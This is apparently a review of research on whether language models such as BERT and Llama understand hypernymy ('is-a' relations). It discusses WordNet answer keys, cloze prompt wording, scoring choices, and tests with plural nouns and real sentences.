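# Do language models grasp hypernymy? Evidence from plurals, rare words and unseen word pairs

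## What hypernymy is and what a systematic grasp of it would mean

Hypernymy is the relation between a general word and a word for a more specific kind of the same thing. *Bird* is a hypernym of *robin*, and *robin* is a hyponym of *bird*. Linguists and computer scientists also call this relation subordination, or the "is-a" relation. People often rely on it to make everyday inferences. Someone who hears that a friend has acquired a collie called Rex can infer that Rex has hair, four legs and a tail, because collies are dogs.

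A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict words. Such a model may well complete "A robin is a" with "bird". It may have learned something general about kinds that it can apply to any noun it has learned to use, or *robin* and *bird* may have appeared together so often in its training text that "bird" is just the likely next word. The difference matters to anyone who wants to rely on a model for cases that nobody has checked.

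### A one-way relation between meanings

The usual working definition comes from WordNet, an English dictionary database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began building by hand in 1985. Miller, Beckwith and colleagues (1993), in *Introduction to WordNet*, call x a hyponym of y if native speakers of English accept sentences of the form "An x is a (kind of) y", such as "A maple is a kind of tree" and "A tree is a kind of plant".

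Here x < y means "x is a hyponym of y". The relation is asymmetrical, so if x < y, then y < x is false. A maple is a kind of tree, but a tree is not a kind of maple. The relation is also transitive, so if x < y and y < z, then x < z. Since a tree is a kind of plant, a maple is too. Because a noun usually has just one immediate hypernym, these properties arrange nouns in a branching hierarchy with the most general words at the top. Scholars differ on whether a word is a hyponym of itself. Hearst (1992), in *Automatic Acquisition of Hyponyms from Large Text Corpora*, allows it, while WordNet's makers avoid entries that list a word as its own hyponym. The choice affects whether "A robin is a robin" is marked right or wrong.

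A hyponym has every feature of its hypernym and at least one more that sets it apart. Maples have all the features of trees, but differ from other trees in the shape of their leaves, the hardness of their wood and the use of their sap for syrup. Researchers use the term "property inheritance" for inferring that a member has its category's features, and they can use such inferences to test for hypernymy without asking for a category name.

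A word can have several correct hypernyms for two reasons. Hypernymy holds between meanings, not spellings, so *orange* has both *fruit* and *colour* as hypernyms. The hierarchy also has many levels, and WordNet places *finch*, *passerine*, *bird*, *vertebrate* and *animal* above *canary*. A careless scoring rule marks some of these correct answers wrong. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models*, point out that if the answer key lists orange–fruit and orange–colour as separate items, and the scorer looks only at the top answer, no model can get more than half marks on *orange*. They instead accept any member of a set of hypernyms. Adding every WordNet sense of each word, and hypernyms up to two steps away, raised the average set from 1.2 hypernyms to 8.9.

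### WordNet and category norms as answer keys

Most studies take their correct answers from WordNet. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that share one meaning: {board, plank} for the piece of timber, {board, committee} for the group of people. Each noun synset has a pointer to its hypernym, so a program can check whether an oak is an organism by following the pointers from *oak* to *tree* to *plant* to *organism*. *WordNet* (Miller, 1995) reports that the database then held more than 118,000 word forms and 90,000 senses, and that about 17% of its words had more than one sense. The lookup software strips plural endings, so a request for *trees* returns the entry for *tree*, and a question about robins is scored against the same answer as a question about a robin.

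WordNet's levels are often finer than those of everyday speech, since few people would say unprompted that a canary is a passerine. Category norms, which psychologists collect by naming a category and asking participants to list its members, are closer to what people say. In the first such study, in 1957, Cohen and co-workers gave people 30 seconds for each of 43 categories. Battig and Montague extended the list to 56 categories in 1969, and a 2004 collection has 70. *Category norms with a cross-sectional sample of adults in the United States* reports responses from 246 adults of different ages to 70 categories. Nine everyday categories from the Battig and Montague list recur in tests of language models: bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower and vegetable. The norms need some filtering before they can serve as an answer key for hypernymy, because for a category such as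 "part of a building" people list windows, doors and roofs, which are parts of a building and not kinds of building.

People also do not treat all members of a category alike. In experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, *robin* came out as the most typical bird and *penguin* as the least, and other experimenters found that people confirm "A robin is a bird" faster than "An ostrich is a bird". Nobody concludes that those people lack the concept of a bird. Miller and colleagues suggest that the delay may reflect how people use the words rather than what the words mean. If a model does better on robins than on ostriches, that difference alone does not set it apart from people.

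### How researchers put the question to a model

A language model processes text as tokens. Common words are single tokens, while rare words are split into several. The model outputs a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary.

There are two main families of language model. Masked models, such as Google's BERT from 2018, learn to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. Autoregressive models, such as GPT, Llama and Qwen, learn to predict the next token from the text before it, and some authors call them "causal". To fill the gap in "A ___ perches in its nest", a masked model can use *perches* and *nest*, but an autoregressive model can use only "A". Cao and colleagues therefore end all their prompts with the gap, so that both kinds of model work from the same words.

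Such a sentence with a gap is a cloze prompt. In an open-vocabulary test, the model's answer is the token it ranks highest. This can penalise a true answer that the answer key leaves out, such as "animal" for *robin*. A closed-vocabulary test compares only the probabilities of a short list of categories. With nine categories, random guessing is right one time in nine.

One gap in a masked model's prompt holds one token, and plenty of hypernyms need more. In the term lists that Jain and Espinosa Anke (2022), in *Distilling Hypernymy Relations from Language Models*, used, the share of terms with a single-token hypernym ran from about 30% for environmental vocabulary to about 70% for one set of scientific terms. Their alternative is to score whole sentences. "Trout is a type of fish" should be more probable than "Trout is a type of mammal". For an autoregressive model the score of a sentence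 with tokens w₁ to wₙ is the product of the probabilities of each token given the ones before it:

score = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

For a masked model, researchers score a sentence by hiding each token in turn, taking its probability given all the others, and multiplying these probabilities. The candidate hypernym whose sentence scores highest counts as the model's answer. Researchers can also ask newer models a direct yes-or-no question.

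Small choices of wording can reveal the answer. "A moth is an ___" rules out eight of the nine everyday categories, because *insect* is the only one that begins with a vowel. Cao and colleagues run every prompt with both "a" and "an" and merge the results. Earlier experimenters mostly chose whichever article fitted the right answer, so some of their models' success may be due to this grammatical cue.

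### Two demands on a systematic grasp

The word "systematic" comes from a debate in cognitive science. Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020), in *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, define systematicity as the property that words make consistent contributions to the meaning of the sentences they appear in. They use an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, that a competent speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "The girl loves John", because both sentences use the same words and grammar. Invented words are a good test of this. English speakers can tell that "All Jabberwocks flug, but some Jabberwocks don't flug" is a contradiction without knowing what "Jabberwock" or "flug" means.

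Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020), in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, turned the idea into two requirements for how a model handles hypernymy. One, which they call syntagmatic generalisation, is that a model that has a fact should be able to use it in different contexts. If it completes "A robin is a ___" with "bird", it should complete "Robins are ___" with "birds" and accept "bird" in place of *robin* in a sentence about something perching in a nest. A consistency test checks this by asking for a fact in two forms and counting it as known only if both answers are right.

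They also require paradigmatic generalisation, meaning that the competence must extend to new words and new pairs. Researchers can look for it with a probing classifier, a small model that they train on the language model's internal vectors for two words to decide whether one is a hypernym of the other. They then test the classifier on words that were absent from its training. This guards against lexical memorisation, in which a classifier learns that *animal* or *vehicle* tends to be the general word in a pair and ignores the other word.

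Not every use of a language model requires it to meet these demands. Ravichander and colleagues distinguish between using a model as a tool for extracting facts from text and treating it as an agent with competences of its own. For extracting facts, a model that gives the right category when asked in the right way can be enough. Only claims about the model's own competence, such as that it understands what a bird is, depend on systematicity.

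### Why text gives the answers away

A correct answer is weak evidence that a model has learned the relation, because the answers are easy to find in text. Hearst showed in 1992 that a few fixed phrases reliably mark hypernymy in ordinary prose, among them "such as", "and other", "or other", "including" and "especially". Her example is an encyclopedia sentence about "the bow lute, such as the Bambara ndang", from which a reader who has never heard of a ndang can infer that it is a kind of bow lute. The same pattern marks more familiar pairs, as in "birds such as robins".

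A program can harvest such pairs without understanding what the words mean. Hearst found 7,067 sentences containing "such as" in 8.6 million words of an encyclopedia. A filter that allowed only nouns without modifiers left 152 relations, including rice and wheat as cereals, granite as a rock, and the occasional mistake, such as king as an institution. Nickel, Kiela and Roller (2018), in *Hearst Patterns Revisited*, report that on the common benchmarks for detecting hypernyms, simple patterns consistently beat methods that compare the contexts in which words occur.

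Jain and Espinosa Anke counted 14,503 occurrences of "is a type of" in BERT's training text and more than 9.3 million of "is a", though most uses of "is a" presumably have nothing to do with categories. A test sentence such as "A robin is a ___" therefore has almost the same form as sentences the model trained on, and the completed sentence may be among them.

### Two explanations and what they predict

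One hypothesis is that models learn the relation. Training rewards correct prediction, and a network that treats robins, sparrows and wrens as members of one category can predict many sentences about all three without storing each one. People generalise this way. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding that people who hear that robins have sesamoid bones extend the fact to sparrows far more readily than to whales.

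The rival hypothesis is recall, in which the model's answers reflect stored co-occurrence, the appearance of two words together in its training text. Ravichander and colleagues describe a model of this kind as "a sophisticated n-gram index", a lookup table of short word sequences. Misra, in *On Semantic Cognition, Inductive Generalization, and Language Models*, writes of "shallow predictive cues". People may rely on recall too. Psychologists argued for years over whether people store "has skin" once, with *animal*, and work out that it applies to canaries, or store it again with each animal, and in 1993 Miller and colleagues still regarded the matter as open. Both hypotheses may be true of the same model, for different words.

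A model that grasps hypernymy and one that recalls text should perform differently on unfamiliar wording. If a model has the relation, changing "A robin is a ___" to "Robins are ___" should hardly affect its accuracy, and it should get the same items right in both forms. A model that relies on recall should do well on forms that are common in text and poorly on others. It should still get some plurals right, because phrases like "birds such as robins" supply many plural pairs. Plural prompts also allow more answers that aren't categories. Miller and Hristea, in *WordNet Nouns*, observe that "Women are numerous" describes the class and no particular woman, and "Robins are ___" can be completed with "numerous" or "common" at least as naturally as with "birds". Restricting answers to a closed list of categories removes most of that problem.

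If models rely on recall, their accuracy should fall as words get rarer. Some decline is also possible if they grasp hypernymy systematically, because a model that has seen a noun only three times has had little chance to learn what it means. Lower accuracy on rare words therefore doesn't show which hypothesis is right. A better test compares nouns that are equally common but differ in how often they appear beside their hypernyms. If models rely on recall, accuracy should be lower for the nouns that rarely appear beside theirs.

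Unseen pairs should separate the hypotheses best. If a noun appears in sentences about perching, nesting and eggs but never near the word *bird*, a model that has learned the relation should still classify it as a bird, while a model that has only memorized pairs has no stored answer. However, a model might also answer "bird" because the noun's contexts resemble those of *robin*, for which it has the answer stored. Similarity differs from hypernymy because it runs equally in both directions, and a robin resembles a sparrow more than it resembles "bird". Testers can reduce this problem by using wrong options that are also similar. Ravichander and colleagues draw theirs from the same broad class as the right answer, so a classifier has to accept *building* for *skyscraper* and reject *vehicle*, another kind of object.

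All of this assumes we know which pairs a model saw in training, but we can seldom know this for real words. Sobotka and colleagues' main criticism of earlier work is that tests on real things cannot control what the model read about them. They instead invent words, write sentences that contain them, and add those sentences to the training text.

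## Fill-in-the-blank tests: how often models name the right category

The simplest test of hypernymy is to give a model sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and count how often it fills the blank with a correct category, such as "bird". Researchers have run this test mostly on BERT. Their estimates of how often BERT's top answer is correct range from 16% to 76%, and much of that spread comes from how the prompt is worded and how answers are marked.

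### Eighteen nouns, with and without "not"

An early fill-in-the-blank test took its sentences from a 1983 psychology study, in which Fischler and co-workers recorded people's brain activity as they read sentences such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a tree". The study used 18 concrete nouns, two for each of nine everyday categories. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) removed the last word of each sentence and gave the rest to two versions of BERT, one with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training) and one with 340 million. She replaced one noun, *bass*, with *salmon* because *bass* has several meanings. She put a full stop after each gap to make the models more likely to supply a single word than to begin a phrase.

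The smaller BERT model ranked the right category first for 7 of the 18 nouns (38.9%) and the larger for 8 (44.4%). Both had it among their top five answers for all 18. In every miss, BERT repeated the noun, as in "A daisy is a daisy", which is true but uninformative. Ettinger also compared one true and one false ending for each noun, such as "bird" and "tree" for *robin*, and both models gave the true one a higher probability every time. She concluded that BERT is "very strong at associating nouns with hypernyms".

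Adding "not" barely changed the answers. The larger model's top five for "A robin is a ___" were *bird*, *robin*, *person*, *hunter* and *pigeon*. For "A robin is not a ___" they were *robin*, *bird*, *penguin*, *man* and *fly*. In all 18 negative sentences, both models gave the false ending a higher probability than the true one. The brain response that Fischler's team measured, which reflects how expected a word is, also favoured "bird" after "not". But that response comes within half a second, and given time people easily recognise that "A robin is not a bird" is false.

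The negative sentences are an odd test, because almost any noun can truthfully complete "A robin is not a ___" and people rarely write such sentences. Ettinger therefore tried sentences that people might say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy". The larger model preferred the true ending for 87.5% of these, against 37.5% of sentences that sounded less natural. She suspects the difference arises because the natural statements appear more often in the training text. If so, BERT may complete "A robin is a ___" correctly because *robin* and *bird* often appear together, whether or not the sentence is negative.

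BERT's answer depends a good deal on the words "is a", and not only on the association between the two nouns. In a control, Ravichander and colleagues removed "is a" and gave BERT only "robin ___". The right category then never came first for any of the 18 nouns, and it reached the top five for only 11% of them. The word "not", however, has little effect on BERT's answer.

### A larger set of nouns and fifty wrong answers

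Eighteen familiar nouns are weak evidence about the rest of the vocabulary. Ravichander and colleagues used WordNet to find more members of the same nine categories, keeping only nouns with a single meaning and excluding names. The resulting 576 nouns included some that many English speakers would struggle with, such as *imaret*, an inn for pilgrims in Turkey. BERT could answer with any word in its vocabulary, and it ranked the right category first for 23.1% of the nouns and in its top five for 49.0%.

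To see what had gone wrong, they sorted a sample of 50 answers:

| What BERT answered | Answers out of 50 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A generic word, often a part of speech | 15 | "An imaret is a noun" |
| A valid hypernym outside the nine categories | 7 | "A bedbug is an animal" |
| A fragment of the noun itself | 6 | "A penknife is a pen" |
| The noun itself | 5 | "A yacht is a yacht" |
| Something the researchers could not explain | 17 | "horse" three times, "dog" twice |

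The seven valid hypernyms were marked wrong only because the answer key lacks them. If the sample is typical, accepting such answers would raise the score from 23% to about 34%. "An imaret is a noun" describes the word and doesn't show whether BERT has any category for imarets. The fragments look more like a misapplied rule. English compounds usually end with their category, and Ravichander and colleagues suspect that BERT has seen many sentences like "a steamboat is a boat". A penknife is a knife, but BERT answered "pen". Ravichander and colleagues also suggest that "horse" and "dog" are BERT's default answers to unfamiliar prompts.

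In another of their examples, BERT reverses the relation. Its first two answers for "An aircraft is a ___" were *glider* and *helicopter*, which are kinds of aircraft. A model that has only learned that these words belong together could easily make this mistake.

When the same researchers made BERT choose among the nine categories, its score rose to 67.5%.

### Ten ways of asking

A low score may also be due to the prompt. A model could have learned that robins are birds and still continue "A robin is a" with something else, since plenty of other words fit. Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, tried to separate missing knowledge from a poor prompt by varying the wording. They tested the smaller BERT model with ten different prompts on 863 words in 25 categories from the Battig and Montague norms, which contain mostly words that almost everybody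 knows.

They marked the answers in several ways. The strictest accepts only the category that the norms list for the word. A looser one ignores BERT's answer when it merely repeats the word, and takes the next answer instead. The loosest also accepts any hypernym that WordNet gives at any level, so that *plant* counts for *oak* as well as *tree*. The main results, in per cent of words for which BERT's first answer was right, were:

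| Prompt | Listed category | Listed category, repeats ignored | Any WordNet hypernym, repeats ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robin is a ___. | 30.3 | 38.7 | 46.6 |
| A robin is a type of ___. | 16.2 | 31.4 | 43.0 |
| a ___, such as a robin | 48.3 | 50.3 | 57.6 |
| My favorite ___ is a robin. | 35.7 | 35.7 | 50.8 |
| A handwritten sentence about the word, then "A robin is a ___." | 42.5 | 44.8 | 48.2 |
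| A sentence from a text collection, then "A robin is a ___." | 29.7 | 33.6 | 40.3 |
| A robin is a ___. So is a sparrow. | 51.7 | 57.4 | 61.5 |
| The same, with a program choosing the second word | 41.2 | 47.2 | 53.1 |

The clearest prompt, "A robin is a type of ___", scored worst. Much of its deficit comes from repetition, since its score nearly doubles when repeats don't count. Hanna and Mareček attribute the rest to the phrase being less common in BERT's training text. The best single-noun prompt used "such as", which they took from Hearst.

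Extra context helped only when it pointed to the category. The researchers acknowledge that their handwritten sentences, such as a remark that a flower smells nice, may have given away part of the answer. Sentences from an existing text collection did not help, because BERT often continued the story instead of naming the word's category. Adding a second word worked best. It shows which meaning is intended, since *orange* next to *purple* can only be a colour. But the experimenters picked the second word from the same category, which required knowing the answer. When a program instead chose the word with the most similar vector (a list of numbers representing a word's typical contexts), the score fell by about ten points but stayed well above that of the plain prompt.

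Jain and Espinosa Anke found the opposite order for two of these prompts. They asked models to arrange specialist vocabularies, such as food or equipment terms, into hierarchies. Averaged over these subjects, "is a type of" earned an F-score of 25.5, and "is a" earned only 7.4. (An F-score combines the share of proposed links that are right with the share of right links that the model proposes.) They attribute this to "is a" having many other uses, and argue that among phrases that clearly signal hypernymy, the most common works best. Their counts only loosely support the second claim. "Is the type of" occurs just 809 times in BERT's training text and scored 24.2, while "is a form of" occurs 9,518 times and scored 22.1. A small grammatical error made a much larger difference, as "is a type", without "of", scored 1.0.

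The two teams used different words, answer keys and marking schemes, so it is hard to say which difference reversed the order. But their results show that no single phrase can be treated as the neutral way to ask. A score on one prompt is a lower limit on what a model can produce, and the model may be able to do much better.

### Right answers marked wrong and catch-all answers

Hanna and Mareček also checked by hand 100 "such as" answers that their automatic scoring had rejected, and found that 35 were correct. For instance, BERT had called embezzlement a felony, which is true but is not the category in the norms. If the same share holds for all the rejected answers, BERT's real score on this prompt is about 66%. The same check on "My favorite ___ is" gave an estimated 76%, up from 35.7%.

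These are BERT's highest scores on an open test, but some of the answers behind them show little about whether it knows the right category. For *medicine*, the "favorite" prompt produced *thing*, *subject* and *topic*, which are hard to call wrong but would suit nearly any noun.

The problem was worse on a second set of 1,500 words, from a 2018 competition in finding hypernyms, which includes people, places and technical terms. With the "such as" prompt, *few* was among BERT's top 15 answers for 438 of the words, presumably because phrases like "a few, such as Minneapolis" are common. With the "favorite" prompt, BERT's first answer was *word* for 305 words and one of four other answers for another 427, so five answers accounted for nearly half of the set. The "is a type of" prompt had the lowest score on the familiar words, but its most common answer covered only 37 of the 1,500. A prompt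 can therefore score well partly because it elicits vague answers that are seldom false.

Hanna and Mareček think some of BERT's success is real learning. BERT can name *crime* as the category in "My favorite ___ is" prompts, and it is unlikely to have read many sentences that begin "My favorite crime is". But they conclude that such prompts cannot distinguish understanding hypernymy from memorising word pairs.

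### What "a" and "an" give away

Ettinger found that BERT usually chose words whose first letter fit the article before the gap. For "A hammer is a ___", the larger model's answers were *hammer*, *tool*, *weapon*, *nail* and *device*. For "A hammer is an ___", they were *object*, *instrument*, *axe*, *implement* and *explosive*. She found a few exceptions, such as "An ant is not a ant".

Scores depend partly on how the experimenter chooses between "a" and "an" before the blank. Ravichander and colleagues used the form that fits the right answer, which makes insects easier. Hanna and Mareček always wrote "a", which made *animal* and *instrument* very unlikely answers. BERT failed on both categories, and this choice explains part of its low score. To correct for it, Hanna and Mareček averaged BERT's answers over "a", "an" and "a type of", but the share of words for which BERT gave the listed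 category stayed at about 30%. Under looser scoring, which ignored repeats and accepted any WordNet hypernym, averaging raised the score from 46.6% to 53.0%, as BERT gave more answers beginning with a vowel.

Plural prompts such as "Robins are ___" need no article, but Hanna and Mareček could not use them because BERT splits many plural category names into several tokens. Cao and colleagues merge the answers for "a" and "an", weighting each set by how often its article occurs in a large collection of American English.

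### Helping BERT with a second example

Hanna and Mareček's success with a second word suggested a way to improve prompts for words that BERT handles badly. Liu, Cohn and Frermann (2023), in *Seeking Clozure*, call the extra word an anchor. Their example is the kea, a New Zealand parrot. BERT may fill the blank in "___ such as keas" with *fish*, but it fills the blank in "___ such as keas and parrots" with *birds*.

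BERT also supplies the anchors. The researchers give it phrases like "such as keas and ___" and collect its ten likeliest words for each. They average each word's probability over the phrases, keep the top five words as anchors, and insert them one at a time into prompts that ask for the category. They then average the results over all the prompts. None of these steps requires knowing the correct category. They tested the larger BERT model on six sets of nouns and counted how often a correct category was among its first ten answers, which is a much easier standard than requiring the first answer to be correct.

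Anchors modestly raised the scores of "is a" prompts on five of the six sets, for example from 42.4% to 47.2% on one and from 60.1% to 64.3% on another. On the sixth, which has many abstract and ambiguous words, the score fell from 46.7% to 43.3%. Anchors did not improve "such as" prompts overall. They helped most with rare nouns and abstract categories. For *gannet*, a seabird, adding anchors changed BERT's answers from *computer*, *net* and *network* to *bird*, *fish* and *dolphin*. For *excitement*, its answers changed from *thrill*, *fear* and *rush* to *emotion*.

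The improvement is hard to interpret. The anchors for *gannet* were *seal*, *dolphin*, *herr*, *whale* and *penguin*, and BERT could answer "bird" from *penguin* alone. But BERT found those anchors itself, so it must have stored something about gannets, at least that they belong with sea creatures. Grouping a word with similar words is useful, but it falls short of knowing what kind of thing the word names. Anchors can also mislead BERT when a word has several meanings. A *fan* may be a person or an appliance, and an anchor that fits one meaning makes BERT less likely to name the category for the other. Some anchors, such as *yes* and *actually*, were noise.

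Liu and colleagues also measured how much the answers depend on the wording. They grouped similar prompts and counted a noun as correct only if every prompt in the group produced a correct category. On the nouns from Ravichander and colleagues, the score for three "is a" wordings was 66.8% when the answers were pooled, but 42.5% when each wording had to produce a correct category, or 49.0% with anchors. For the six wordings of the "such as" type, the score fell from 66.1% to 32.8%, and anchors raised it to 39.9%. One reason for the inconsistency is that about 30% of the answers to plain "is a" prompts included words from the same level of the hierarchy, as in "a dog is a cat".

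### Models against people

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how people would do on the same questions. Cao and colleagues gave seven hypernymy prompts for each of 687 nouns to six models and to people. The masked models are two sizes of BERT and two of RoBERTa, a later model of the same type that learned from about ten times as much text. The autoregressive models are the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3, from 2024. The researchers recruited 48 people online and had four people answer each question with up to five nouns. They included trick questions such as "The earth rotates around the ___" to check that people were paying attention.

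The study has two main measures, both based on its sets of acceptable hypernyms. Soundness is the share of questions on which the top answer belongs to the noun's set:

soundness = (questions with an acceptable first answer) ÷ (all questions)

Completeness is the share of a noun's acceptable hypernyms that appear among the model's top answers. If a noun has eight acceptable hypernyms and a model gives two of them in its first eight answers, its completeness is 0.25. Both measures average over the seven prompts, so a model needs good answers to all of them to score well.

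The researchers tested six relations between words, and people did best on antonymy (opposites), with a soundness of 0.90. On the other five, including hypernymy, people scored between 0.54 and 0.75 in soundness, while the best model typically scored about 0.30. In completeness, people scored between 0.38 and 0.50 on these five relations, and every model scored below 0.25. On hypernymy, the better Llama model beat the best masked model by 0.07 in soundness but did no better in completeness. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.01 lower than the 8-billion-parameter one on each measure.

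The averages hide large differences between prompts. For hypernymy, the best result that each model reached on any single prompt was:

| Model | Parameters | Best soundness | Prompt that gave it | Best completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 110 million | 0.22 | is a subordinate type of | 0.22 |
| BERT, larger | 340 million | 0.34 | is a subordinate type of | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 125 million | 0.27 | is a subordinate type of | 0.23 |
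| RoBERTa, larger | 355 million | 0.47 | is a type of | 0.26 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.42 | is a | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 0.46 | is a kind of | 0.22 |

When each model gets its best prompt, Llama's lead disappears, and the larger RoBERTa matches a model about 200 times its size. Three of the four masked models did best with "is a subordinate type of", a phrase that is surely rare in ordinary writing. This doesn't fit well with the idea that prompts work because they copy common sentences from the training text. On hypernymy, the spread of scores varied from prompt to prompt for all six models, but the researchers found no good evidence that it did for people.

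Some of the gap between people and models comes from the set-up. The human score is for the most common answer among four people, which is likely to be better than one person's first thought. The researchers told the participants, but not the models, to answer with single nouns. An autoregressive model can continue "An answer is similar to a" with any word, and on that synonym prompt the second choices of the two Llama models were "in" and "but". People also fell well short of a perfect score, so the answer sets must leave out many reasonable answers.

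Other findings are harder to attribute to the test set-up. Across all six relations, 3.8% of the human answer lists contained no acceptable answer, compared with 22.3% for the larger BERT, the best of the models on this measure. The Llama models also often failed to separate hypernyms from hyponyms. Cao and colleagues measured how much higher a model ranks words in the right relation than words in another, on a scale where 0 means no separation. When the prompt asked for hypernyms, the Llama models scored below 0.20 on separating them from hyponyms. Like BERT when it answered that an aircraft is a glider, they found related words but did not reliably get the direction right.

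Other open tests of autoregressive models have given the models more help. In a 2024 study described by Cao and colleagues, Tseng and co-workers gave the definition of each word before asking directly for its hypernym. They scored each answer by its closeness to the right one in WordNet, where 1 means the same word. Pythia, an open model with 12 billion parameters, averaged 0.51 on nouns and 0.28 on verbs.

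*Inferring Adjective Hypernyms with Language Models* (2025) extends the open test to adjectives. It compares SmolLM, a small general-purpose model, with TaxoLLaMa, which was trained to list hypernyms, testing both before and after further training on adjectives. Each model sees either the adjective alone or the adjective with its definition. The scores are hard to compare because TaxoLLaMa gives a list while the others give one word, and a longer list is more likely to include the right answer. Because TaxoLLaMa was trained on hypernyms, its score also doesn't measure how much a model learns about hypernymy from ordinary text.

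## Paired tests: the same question with plural nouns

If BERT scored 50% on each of two prompts, it might have named the right category for the same half of the nouns both times, or for opposite halves. To check for such differences, Ravichander and colleagues asked BERT about each of their 576 nouns twice, once with a singular prompt such as "A robin is a ___" and once with a plural one such as "Robins are ___". They took BERT's answer to be whichever of the nine everyday categories it gave the highest probability, and made the category names plural for the plural prompt.

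BERT chose the right category for 67.5% of the nouns in the singular, 44.1% in the plural and 36.6% in both. In numbers of nouns, that is:

| | Right in the plural | Wrong in the plural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the singular | 211 | 178 | 389 |
| Wrong in the singular | 43 | 144 | 187 |
| Total | 254 | 322 | 576 |

BERT got 389 nouns right in the singular but only 211 of them (54%) right in the plural, though most English speakers would hardly notice the change. Some mistakes involved very common words. BERT's first choice was "trees" for "cars are ___" and "flowers" for "robins are ___".

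The two sets of answers are still related. BERT got the plural right for 54% of the nouns it had got right in the singular, but for only 23% (43 of 187) of those it had got wrong. If the two results were independent, about 172 nouns would have been right in both forms (389 × 254 ÷ 576). The actual number was 211, about halfway between 172 and the maximum possible, 254. BERT seems to have some information about particular nouns that it can use in either sentence, and a good deal more that it can use only in the singular one.

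BERT chose the right category for all 18 familiar nouns from Ettinger's study when they were singular, and for 14 of them when they were plural.

The drop with plural nouns is large, but BERT did not lose the categories altogether. Its score of 44.1% is four times that of random guessing (11.1%) and nearly twice that of always naming the largest category (22.9%). Later researchers have nonetheless cited this result as a clear failure. Cao and colleagues say it shows that BERT's knowledge of hypernymy is not robust, and Hanna and Mareček write that BERT "fails" with plural nouns.

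### How simpler methods compare

Ravichander and colleagues ran the same test on several simpler methods. One was the control with only the noun and the gap, as in "robin ___". The others used static word vectors, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, whatever sentence it appears in. The vectors came from word2vec, trained on news articles; GloVe, built from counts of which words occur together; and FastText, which also uses fragments of each word's spelling. For each noun, the researchers chose the category whose vector was closest in direction to the noun's. The last column below shows the share of correct singular answers that were also correct in the plural.

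| Method | Singular (%) | Plural (%) | Both (%) | Survived the change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full sentence | 67.5 | 44.1 | 36.6 | 54 |
| BERT, noun and gap only | 30.6 | 39.8 | 20.7 | 68 |
| word2vec | 60.6 | 54.7 | 43.8 | 72 |
| GloVe | 58.2 | 50.2 | 35.2 | 61 |
| FastText | 12.2 | 11.1 | 1.9 | 16 |

Adding "is a" to the singular noun raised BERT's score by 37 points, while adding "are" to the plural noun raised it by only 4 points (about 25 nouns). Nearly all of BERT's success with plurals could therefore come from the noun alone. BERT seems to produce a category in response to "is a" but mostly not in response to "are".

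The word2vec vectors did better than BERT in the plural and got 252 nouns right in both forms, against BERT's 211. But this method measures only similarity, so it cannot tell which of two words is the hypernym. It succeeds because words for birds occur in similar contexts to *bird*. So a good score on the paired test does not show that a method grasps hypernymy. A poor score is more informative, provided the two prompts ask the same question.

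### Replacing the noun in a real sentence

Ravichander and colleagues also tested whether BERT could supply the category in ordinary prose. They took sentences from Wikipedia, removed the noun and had BERT choose among the nine categories to fill the gap.

Suitable sentences were hard to find, and only 186 nouns got one. The sentence could not contain the name of the category, and it had to make sense with the category in place of the noun. "The New York Public Library was built in the 1890's" passes, because a building can be built, but "The New York Public Library fired John" does not. The sentence also had to rule out other categories, so an appeal to save the robin fails, because it could just as well be about an insect. It also had to remain true after the change, which excludes a sentence about the largest salmon in a lake, since the largest fish there may not be a salmon.

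BERT chose the right category for 73.7% of the 186 nouns, its best result on the larger set. Always choosing the most frequent category would have scored 31.7%. Unlike in the other tasks, though, BERT never sees the noun. In one sentence, a surgeon uses an awl to make tiny fractures in bone. BERT can infer from the surgeon and the bone that the missing word is a tool, even if it doesn't know what an awl is. The result shows that BERT can work out a missing noun's category from the rest of the sentence, but it is weak evidence that BERT connects *awl* with *tool*.

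BERT was right in the singular, in the plural and in the Wikipedia sentence for 62 of the 186 nouns (33.3%). A program that always gave the most frequent category would have been right on all three for 59 nouns. BERT was right on all three for 50% of Ettinger's nouns. Ravichander and colleagues treat these scores as further evidence that BERT's knowledge is not systematic. But BERT can fail on a noun because it misread the Wikipedia sentence, and that error has nothing to do with what it associates with the noun.

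### Does the plural prompt ask the same question?

Inferring a lack of systematic knowledge from the drop assumes that the two prompts differ only in grammatical number. They also differ in several other ways, most of which make the plural prompt harder.

The most important difference is that "A robin is a ___" requires a noun, while "Robins are ___" can also end in "common" or "singing". This comes from how English forms generics, which are sentences such as "Birds fly" that state something about a kind without a word like "all" or "most". *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the forms that English allows: a plural without an article ("potatoes"), a singular with "a" or "the" ("a potato", "the potato"), and a mass noun ("potato"). The plural without an article, or bare plural, is very flexible. It allows claims such as "Robins are common", which sound odd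 with "a" ("A robin is common").

Bare plurals also allow exceptions. People accept "Birds fly" although penguins don't. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024) distinguishes majority generics, such as "Ravens are black", from generics that are true of only a minority of the kind and from "striking" ones, which report something dangerous. People accept the striking generic "Ticks carry Lyme disease" although few ticks do. "Robins are birds", which is true of every robin because of what robins are, is therefore only one of many kinds of statement that begin with a bare plural. A model trained on ordinary text could reasonably predict something other than a category after "Robins are".

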